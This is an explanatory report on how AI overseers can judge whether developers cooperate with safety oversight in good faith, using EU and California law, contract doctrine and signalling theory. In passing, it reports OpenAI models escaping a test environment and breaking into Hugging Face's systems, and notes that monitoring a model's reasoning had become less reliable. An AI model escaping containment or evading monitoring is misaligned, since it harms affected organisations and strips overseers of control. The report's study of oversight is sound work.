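# How to Tell Whether an AI Developer Is Cooperating with Safety Oversight in Good Faith

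## What overseers ask of AI developers, and why they must judge motive

Safety oversight of artificial intelligence means checking, from outside a company, whether its AI models are dangerous and whether it has the danger under control. Overseers did not train the models, and most of the records, test results and witnesses are inside the company. They therefore have to judge the company as well as its models, and decide whether it is helping them reach a correct answer or steering them towards a reassuring one.

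### The parties and their vocabulary

In this report, a *developer* is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models that can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The legal term for these companies is "provider" in European law and "frontier developer" in Californian law. The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models at a given time.

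An *overseer* is anyone charged with checking a developer's safety, and overseers differ a good deal in what they can require. Regulators have legal powers. The most important regulator here is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have technical staff but test unreleased models only when developers let them. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private research organisations whose access depends on their agreements with developers.

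All of them want to see the results of *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, another whether it deceives its users when it has the chance. The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that gets one attempt and no software tools may fail a task that it would finish with ten attempts and good tools. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline a task it could easily do. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to draw it out.

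Developers also produce two kinds of document that overseers rely on. A *safety framework* sets out the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. For example, the developer might tighten security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A *model report* explains what the developer tested on a particular model, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers often publish these reports as "system cards".

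### What the European Union can demand

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. According to the European Commission's summary, providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most large developers meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which creates a presumption that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, and they send a model report before putting a model with systemic risk on the European market.

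These duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the AI Office now has a set of escalating powers.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation a provider already keeps, or any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first such requests went out on 24 August 2026.

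The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office test a model itself, or have independent experts do it, if the written information was insufficient to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The provider must then give the Office access to the model, including the source code if necessary.

In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not leave in place technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions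 in its logs would learn what worried the evaluators and could train its next model on those questions.

If the findings are bad, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare the matter closed.

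The European Commission's *Article 101* backs these requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A provider can be fined if it "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access. In urgent cases, the July regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement and before formal proceedings open.

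These powers are weaker before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the *New York Times*'s assessment that it was unclear how the Act applied to the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

### What California and Washington can demand

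California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls for four documents.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who reads it |
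|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report (the Californian model report) | All covered developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
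| Critical safety incident report | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |

A critical safety incident can be a death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

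SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 92, so California can read what a developer writes but cannot demand the model and test it. The state's only other source is the developer's safety staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor will check only whether the developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

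The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement that stems from a June 2026 executive order. The order called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Among other evidence, the analysis cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

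### Who holds the information

Developers know more about their models than overseers do, and this limits even the European powers, which look formidable on paper. The developer holds the models, including versions that nobody outside has heard of, along with the logs of what they did and the results of every test it ran, including the tests it dropped. It also employs the staff who could explain them. Economists call this an asymmetry of information, and a legal right to ask questions removes only part of it. An Article 91 request has to specify the information sought, and an official who does not know that an experiment took place will have trouble asking for its results.

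The developer also often decides what gets tested, how and when. Californian law requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework and picks the thresholds in it. A vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. Transparency reports must state how much outside evaluators took part, but a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that they hardly did. The European Code goes further and recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty working days with a model before release.

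The choices a developer makes within a test can matter as much as the choice to run it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it sometimes refused during tests meant to measure what it *can* do, so OpenAI had to decide how to score refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is given 100 hacking tasks, solves 20, fails 50 and refuses 30. It scores 20% if refusals count as failures, 29% if they are excluded, and 50% if they count as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the most cautious option, and disclosed that it had done so. But nobody required it to present this as a judgement call, and if another developer published only a score, readers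 couldn't tell how refusals had been counted.

The Code names the stages at which developers must disclose information but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. Martino Lena thinks more access would not fix this, because outside experts would still be grading against standards that the developers set. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since an evaluator with the access that the July regulation permits could rerun the hacking tasks and score them all three ways. But access cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, or when a developer has tested enough.

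Rerunning tests takes people, and the EU unit with the new powers is small. It had 36 staff when the powers came into force, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late September it had about 40, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Uuk, and Politis describes further recruitment in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even with twice the staff, the unit would have to divide its time among all the providers it oversees, several of which release new models every few months.

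Much of European oversight therefore still depends on developers' own statements. In November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. In the letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing use and evaluation results.

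### Three decisions that turn on motive

An overseer in this position cannot check everything, and some things it would like to check cannot be checked at all. It therefore relies on its judgment of the developer, whether or not that judgment is written down. Three decisions in particular depend on it.

Overseers must judge motive partly to decide how much to verify. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only where the written information is insufficient, and whether it is sufficient depends partly on the developer's motive. If the developer is trying to inform the Office, the Office can accept most of the answers as they stand and spend its few testers on another company. If the developer is trying to manage what the Office believes, the Office should keep checking even when the file looks complete. Too much suspicion ties up scarce staff on an honest company's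 models, while too little leaves a dangerous model untested.

Overseers must also decide how leniently to treat a lapse. Suppose a developer in California reports an incident on the nineteenth day instead of the fifteenth. Its engineers may have mistaken the incident for an ordinary software fault at first, or its managers may have understood it immediately and held the report until after a product launch. Few people would want the same response to both, even though the report is four days late in either case. The law allows overseers to treat them differently. Article 101 applies only to intentional or negligent conduct and has the Commission weigh the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, along with any commitments the provider has made. SB 53 exempts a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

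The hardest question is whether to accept a claim that nobody outside the company can check. SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but the public sees only the description. Promises raise the same difficulty. The Astra system card reports that monitoring the model's reasoning, one of the main ways to catch a model planning something it should not, had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as intended), and promised to accept no further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning. No test today can show whether OpenAI will keep that promise with the next model.

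Sometimes everyone can see what a developer did, but overseers cannot verify why. In 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena observes that good faith, commercial judgement, outside pressure or some mixture of them could explain either decision. An institute deciding how to treat the next refusal has to choose among those explanations with much less information than the company has.

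## What good faith means, and how it differs from compliance, candour and ability

An overseer has to decide what good faith means before judging whether a developer is acting in good faith. American contract lawyers have had the most practice at this, because their contracts carry an implied duty of good faith and judges regularly rule on who broke it. The lawyers use the phrase in two senses, and they still disagree about whether one idea lies behind both.

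### Honesty and reasonable standards

In the narrower sense, good faith requires only honesty. Under *Cal. Civ. Code § 1103.7* (1999), people who sell homes in California must make certain disclosures in good faith, which means "honesty in fact in the conduct of the transaction". A seller who sincerely believes that her house lies outside the flood zone meets this standard, even if she could have found her mistake by glancing at the official map.

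The wider sense of good faith adds a standard of conduct. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, originally required only honesty in fact from most people. Merchants also had to observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A 2001 revision extended the fair-dealing requirement to almost everyone the Code covers, and most states have adopted that change.

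The difference between the two senses matters for AI developers. Suppose a company's head of safety tells a regulator that a new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. She believes it, but her team made only a token effort to get the model to help. An overseer that asks only for honesty would have to accept her answer. It would also give every developer a reason not to test thoroughly, since a company that never runs a worrying test can sincerely report that it knows of no danger. The wider sense removes that incentive by also requiring good testing. Its weakness is that it needs a recognised standard for that testing, and developers still set much of the standard themselves.

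### Two accounts of the duty

In a 1968 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, the legal scholar Robert Summers argued that good faith has no general meaning of its own. He called it an "excluder", a phrase that rules things out. What a judge means by it depends on the bad behaviour the judge has in mind. For example, good faith means disclosing important facts if a seller hid a defect, and reading the contract fairly if one side twisted its language.

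The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law, takes a similar approach. The commentary to section 205 says that a complete catalogue of bad faith is impossible, then lists five types that courts have recognised. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI oversight, though the examples here are invented.

| Type of bad faith in the commentary | What an AI developer might do |
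|---|---|
| Evading the spirit of the bargain | Split a major release into small updates, so that none is big enough to require a new report |
| Lack of diligence and slacking off | Leave one junior engineer to answer all of a regulator's questions |
| Wilfully imperfect performance | Give evaluators a copy of the model with a fault the company knows about |
| Abusing a power to specify terms | Define a danger threshold so that no realistic test result could meet it |
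| Interfering with the other side's performance, or failing to cooperate in it | Close the evaluators' accounts halfway through a test |

Under the same commentary, subterfuge and evasion breach the duty of good faith even when the person believes their conduct is justified.

Steven Burton thought a list like this gave judges no method for deciding new cases, and he proposed one in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1980. Contracts often leave a decision to one party, such as how much to buy or whether the goods are satisfactory. By signing, that party gives up certain opportunities, and it acts in bad faith if it uses its discretion to take them back. An Alabama case from 1979 fits this pattern. A broker had agreed to buy potatoes at $4.25 per hundredweight, provided they were satisfactory for making crisps. After the market price fell to about $2, the broker began rejecting the potatoes as unsatisfactory,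 although the contract let it reject them only for poor quality and not because the price had fallen.

Burton's account suits AI oversight well because so much of that oversight leaves decisions to the developer. SB 53 resembles a bargain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law under which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. In return for writing its own rules, a developer gives up the freedom to ignore them. If it later interprets a threshold so generously that no model ever crosses it, it has taken that freedom back. It is hard to know exactly what the developer gave up, because that depends on how one reads its rules. Summers's approach helps because an overseer can often recognise an evasive reading before anyone has agreed on the best one.

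Both accounts support the working definition that a developer acts in good faith when it engages honestly with the purpose of oversight, and not only with the wording of the rules. That purpose is for the overseer to reach an accurate view of the danger, even when that view is bad for the developer's business.

### Compliance, candour, ability, agreement and altruism

Compliance is the easiest of these to mistake for good faith because it is the easiest to check. Suppose an official asks for "all evaluations of cyberattack capability" and a developer leaves out its most alarming experiment because the team had filed it under "software engineering". The developer can defend the wording of its answer, but it has still misled the official. A company can also break a rule in good faith, for example by filing an incident report late because of an honest mistake.

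Candour, the willingness to tell people things, is part of good faith but not enough on its own. If a developer announces that it skipped half its safety tests to meet a launch date, it has been candid, but nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Good faith also doesn't require telling everyone everything. A developer that keeps the details of a bioweapons test out of its public report but shows them to a government institute may serve oversight better than one that publishes them.

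A developer can be honest with a regulator and still be unable to provide the information it needs. Suppose a small developer's model causes an incident, and the company finds that its system has overwritten the logs. It tells the regulator the same day, but the regulator still can't find out what happened. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have less of an excuse, because they acknowledge in it that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it, and that they therefore need record-keeping in place beforehand. The same passage establishes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which protects developers that report their own mistakes. But ability depends partly on what a developer chooses to do. A company with billions in revenue can afford log storage, and if it loses the logs a second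 time, it starts to look as if it didn't bother to keep them. That is a lack of diligence, even if the staff are sincere.

A developer that cooperates only for profit can still act in good faith. For example, its bank customers might refuse to buy a model that outside evaluators haven't examined, so it gives the evaluators everything they ask for and a few things they didn't know to ask for. The evaluators get an accurate picture, whatever the company's motive. Requiring altruism would disqualify nearly every business. But the motive helps predict what the developer will do later. If the banks stop caring, it may stop being open, so an overseer can trust what it hears today without assuming the openness will last.

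Open refusal is harder to classify. A developer might refuse to send its model's weights to a government institute because it thinks the institute's computers are insecure, say so, and offer supervised testing on its own premises. It disagrees with the overseer, and it is also breaking the law if the institute is legally entitled to the weights. But the institute knows exactly what it has not seen, so it is better off than one that received a doctored copy and believed it was real. Similarly, American labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith but does not require them to agree to any proposal.

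The Restatement's commentary recognises that bad faith can be overt, so openness alone does not make a refusal acceptable. A developer that says "we won't show you, because you can't make us" is honest but ignores the purpose of oversight. The first refusal is different because it came with a reason that someone can examine and an offer that would meet the institute's legitimate need. The overseer should test both. If the institute fixes its security and the developer still refuses, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

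### Whether a company can have a motive

These examples all treat the developer as one person, but large companies rarely behave that way. Suppose a developer's evaluation team tests a model thoroughly and records that it crossed a danger threshold, but executives remove that finding from the version sent to the regulator. When the regulator interviews the evaluators, it finds that they are careful and believe in their work, and this reassures it about the company even though the company has just deceived it.

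Courts have long held companies responsible for states of mind without supposing that companies have minds. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and sometimes assign one person's intent to another, so legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's inner life. The article is mainly about AI agents, but its evidence comes from ordinary law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer that he was serious.

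Legal systems differ over whose state of mind counts as the company's. US federal courts generally attribute to a company the intent of any employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English criminal law traditionally looked only to the few people who were the company's "directing mind and will", which made large companies hard to convict. In 2023 Parliament widened the test to cover senior managers who commit economic crimes. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach of data-protection law even if its management knew nothing about it. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act also require intention or negligence, so the AI Office will probably argue for the same approach, though the ruling concerned a different law.

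Combining what different employees know can show that a company knew something, but it is harder to show intent that way. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. An appeals court approved the instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew in total, so it was no defence that one clerk knew about the withdrawals and a different clerk knew the reporting rule. Other courts have limited this approach. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on false claims by a government contractor, refused to let a jury find fraud by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by different people. That limit seems right. If an engineer knows that a model crossed a threshold and a lawyer tells the regulator that it didn't, the company can be said to have known the truth. But the engineer and the lawyer may never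 have spoken, so it doesn't follow that anyone meant to deceive.

When a company's evaluators are sincere, the motives that matter most are those of the people who decide what reaches the overseer. Although the evaluators' honesty is good evidence about the quality of the original test, it is poor evidence about the report the overseer receives. SB 53's whistleblower protections give evaluators a way to bypass their managers. As LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they cover reports that a large developer has made materially false statements about its safety framework or is not following it. The legislature dropped contractors from these protections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so a tester hired on contract takes a larger risk by speaking up.

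### Process and substance

Hans Blix, who led the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, distinguished cooperation on process from cooperation on substance in *An Update on Inspection*, his report to the Security Council on 27 January 2003 (Blix, 2003). The distinction transfers easily to AI. Process meant access and practical arrangements, and Iraq had done rather well on it. Inspectors had entered every site they wanted to see, including presidential sites and private homes, with only one delay. Iraq had helped them set up offices and provided good services for their aircraft, though it would not guarantee the safety of a surveillance plane without extra conditions.

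Substance meant declaring every weapons programme, and then either handing over what remained or producing evidence that nothing did. "It is not enough to open doors," Blix told the Council. Iraq had submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on time, but most of it reprinted earlier documents, and Blix found no new evidence in it that would settle the open questions. According to an Iraqi air force document, Iraq dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in the war with Iran. Iraq had declared 19,500, which left 6,500 unexplained. Iraq had also resubmitted an old document without a table showing an import of material for growing bacteria. Someone had renumbered the pages, so Blix thought the omission looked deliberate.

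An AI developer can create accounts for evaluators within a day, answer every email and publish a 200-page system card without anyone outside learning which tests it abandoned or why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A small regulator may be tempted to treat prompt replies and published documents as cooperation because they are easy to count.

Later events in Iraq show why poor cooperation should not be treated as proof of concealment. By 7 March, according to the United Nations (2003), Blix was reporting that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since January and that Iraq had accepted the destruction of one type of missile. The American-led invasion began on 20 March. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had failed to account for weapons that it mostly no longer had, partly because it had destroyed them in secret and kept poor proof. Its poor cooperation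 on substance showed that the inspectors could not confirm disarmament, but it did not show that the weapons existed. In January, Blix had declined to presume either guilt or innocence. An overseer whose questions go unanswered should likewise conclude that it doesn't know whether the model is safe, and limit the model's use accordingly, without claiming that the developer must be hiding something.

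### Good faith in AI rules

SB 53 uses both of the contract lawyers' senses of good faith. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from misleading people about how they implement their safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). A statement has to meet both conditions, so the honest head of safety with the poor test would not necessarily be exempt. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the exemption among amendments that softened the bill, alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption applies only to statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its own framework cannot rely on it, even if it acted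 honestly.

In Europe, the idea first appeared as a grace period. When the code of practice came out in July 2025, the European Commission promised that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them towards full compliance. This postponed judgement, because any company that signed the code was presumed to be acting in good faith, whatever it then did, until the year ended and enforcement began.

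The code also contains a more lasting rule about interpretation. Signatories accept that its commitments must be read in light of their objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that when in doubt they must read the appendix on types of risk in good faith. A signatory therefore cannot easily defend a reading that fits the wording but defeats the objective. Under California's SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, and the first public dispute under that law was about how to read one.

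### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections the framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

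The clause at issue is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for the risks at each capability level and another for the safeguards. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developers while they use it inside the company. The entry has no further condition. According to the risk column, a model able to get past OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

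OpenAI answered that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this model had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

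The critics' reading of the wording is more convincing. A separate table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model with long-range autonomy, whether its dangerous ability is in hacking or biology. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, long before the dispute, also took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggered these safeguards.

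OpenAI can fairly argue that if only an autonomous model could do the damage described in the risk column, it makes sense to reserve the safeguards for autonomous models. But that argument depends on knowing whether the model is autonomous, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes. The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. The US government's testing centre, however, saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

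OpenAI also resolved its two uncertainties in opposite directions. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, even though it could not prove it. But it proceeded as if the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it also could not confidently rule out. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary even under its own reading of the clause.

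OpenAI does fairly well on the narrow test of honesty. It published its interpretation of the clause and the weakness of its autonomy tests. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only after the fact, would not meet the framework's standard for internal safeguards. A company bent on concealment would have left much of this out. OpenAI does worse on the wider test of reasonable conduct. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so OpenAI could have rewritten the clause in January. Instead, it announced its reading in the document that accompanied the launch, when the other reading would have been burdensome. In Burton's terms, the question is whether OpenAI had given up the option of using such a model widely inside the company without those safeguards, and the plain text suggests that it had. This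 doesn't settle whether someone chose the convenient reading on purpose or noticed the problem late.

No public ruling appears to have followed, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework is legally binding. Nolan's February report treated it as binding under SB 53, but in July *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a voluntary commitment. By then OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face after reportedly operating on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt.

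In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

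The new governance framework soon led to another dispute. It commits OpenAI to placing each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any major model released since May, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident that it had complied with the law. This dispute is harder to explain as a disagreement about wording, because the critics pointed to a missing assessment.

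## When conduct is evidence of motive

OpenAI's conduct in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with having drafted a clause badly and noticed late, but also with wanting to escape a burdensome safeguard. Most conduct is ambiguous in this way, so an overseer has to ask how likely a sincere developer and a strategic one would each be to do the same thing. An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere developer is more likely to do it.

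Here a *sincere developer* wants the overseer to reach the right conclusion about its models, and a *strategic developer* wants the overseer to reach a favourable one. Real companies employ people of both kinds and can change over time, but these idealised types make the comparison possible.

### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of an act is the probability that a sincere developer would do it, divided by the probability that a strategic developer would. If the ratio is 1, the act should not change the overseer's opinion, however admirable the act looks. A ratio above 1 is evidence of sincerity, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The overseer multiplies its old odds that the developer is sincere by the ratio to get its new odds.

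Suppose an overseer thinks a developer is 60% likely to be sincere, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. (All figures in this example are invented.) The developer then meets a deadline for handing over documents. Sincere developers do this 95% of the time, and strategic ones do it 85% of the time because missing a deadline attracts unwanted attention. Meeting the deadline therefore multiplies the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12, which raises the overseer's confidence only to about 63%.

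Next, the developer volunteers a damaging test result that nobody outside the company could have discovered. Suppose sincere developers do this 50% of the time and strategic ones 10%. The rate for sincere developers is only 50% because cautious lawyers can prevent disclosure even at honest companies. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises confidence that the developer is sincere to about 89%.

Now suppose that strategic developers have learned that overseers reward confessions, and so volunteer such results 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the same confession raises the overseer's estimate from 63% to only about 68%. The developer has behaved no differently, but its confession is weaker evidence because a strategic developer would now often make it too.

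Failing to perform a routine act is stronger evidence than performing it. On the same figures, 5% of sincere developers and 15% of strategic ones miss the deadline, a ratio of one third, so a missed deadline would cut the overseer's confidence from 60% to 33%. A developer therefore gains little trust by being punctual and can lose a lot by being late, at least if the overseer can rule out innocent causes. By contrast, the developer that volunteered a result gained trust but would have lost none by keeping quiet, because the overseer would not have known there was anything to volunteer.

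Nobody has a record of past developers sorted into sincere and strategic, so an overseer has to estimate these probabilities by judgement. Rough estimates are often enough. If the ratio for the volunteered result were anywhere from 3 to 8, confidence would end up between 83% and 93%. The more common mistake is to leave out the bottom half of the ratio. People count a long safety report in a company's favour because an honest company would have published one, without asking whether a dishonest company would have published one too. Iraq delivered its weapons declaration on time, but a government with something to hide would have done the same.

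### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that require no sacrifice to send, commit the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be useful between parties who want the same thing. Evaluators can usually believe a developer about which version of a software tool works best with its model, because both sides want the test to run. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 paper that such messages carry less information as the parties' interests diverge. A statement like "we take safety extremely seriously" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because every developer makes it.

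In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine and said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The proposal could not show whether he was right, because it required nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agreed. A company could make such a proposal whether or not it wanted to slow down. Anthropic recognised a similar problem between companies and said that any pause would need a credible way for the leading labs to show they had slowed.

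Legal penalties can make a developer's statements more credible. A developer risks a heavy fine if it misleads the AI Office in reply to a formal request, so its answer is better evidence than the same statement in a blog post. California's penalties are much smaller and add less credibility, at least for a company with billions in revenue.

Actions can carry information that words cannot, and the economist Michael Spence explained how in a 1973 paper on the job market. Employers cannot see directly how able an applicant is. Suppose that able people find a degree less of a struggle than others do. If the extra pay is worth the struggle to them but not to anyone else, only able people will get degrees, and employers can rely on the degree even if it taught nothing useful. A signal separates two types in this way when the benefit of being believed lies between its cost to one type and its cost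 to the other:

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the strategic

Suppose an overseer's trust is worth $20 million to a developer, because trusted companies face fewer inspections. Opening all its test logs costs a sincere developer $5 million in staff time. A strategic developer would have to spend $50 million to repair or disguise what its logs contain. Only the sincere developer opens its logs, so the overseer can tell the two apart. If trust became worth $60 million, the strategic developer would spend the $50 million and open its logs too. If trust were still worth $20 million but the overseer's paperwork raised the sincere developer's cost to $25 million, neither would open its logs.

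The total cost of an action therefore matters less than the difference between what it costs a sincere company and what it costs a strategic one. A $100 million donation to safety research costs both the same, so it does little to distinguish them. The strategic company may even be more eager to donate, because a company with more to hide gains more from being trusted.

### The CSET brief of 2023

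In October 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a brief that applied the theory of signals to AI. It was written before the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 became law. The brief defined costly signals as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it fails to follow through, and described four kinds.

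| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it goes back on a public commitment | Public promises to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
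| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money depending on what it does later | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; help in developing standards |

These categories describe when a sender bears the cost of a signal, whereas Spence's condition concerns which senders bear a higher cost. An overseer needs to know both. Interpretable models, for example, are easier to debug and to sell to cautious customers, so a strategic developer might recover its investment as easily as a sincere one. Continuing verification is more promising because a company with something to hide risks discovery at every check. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

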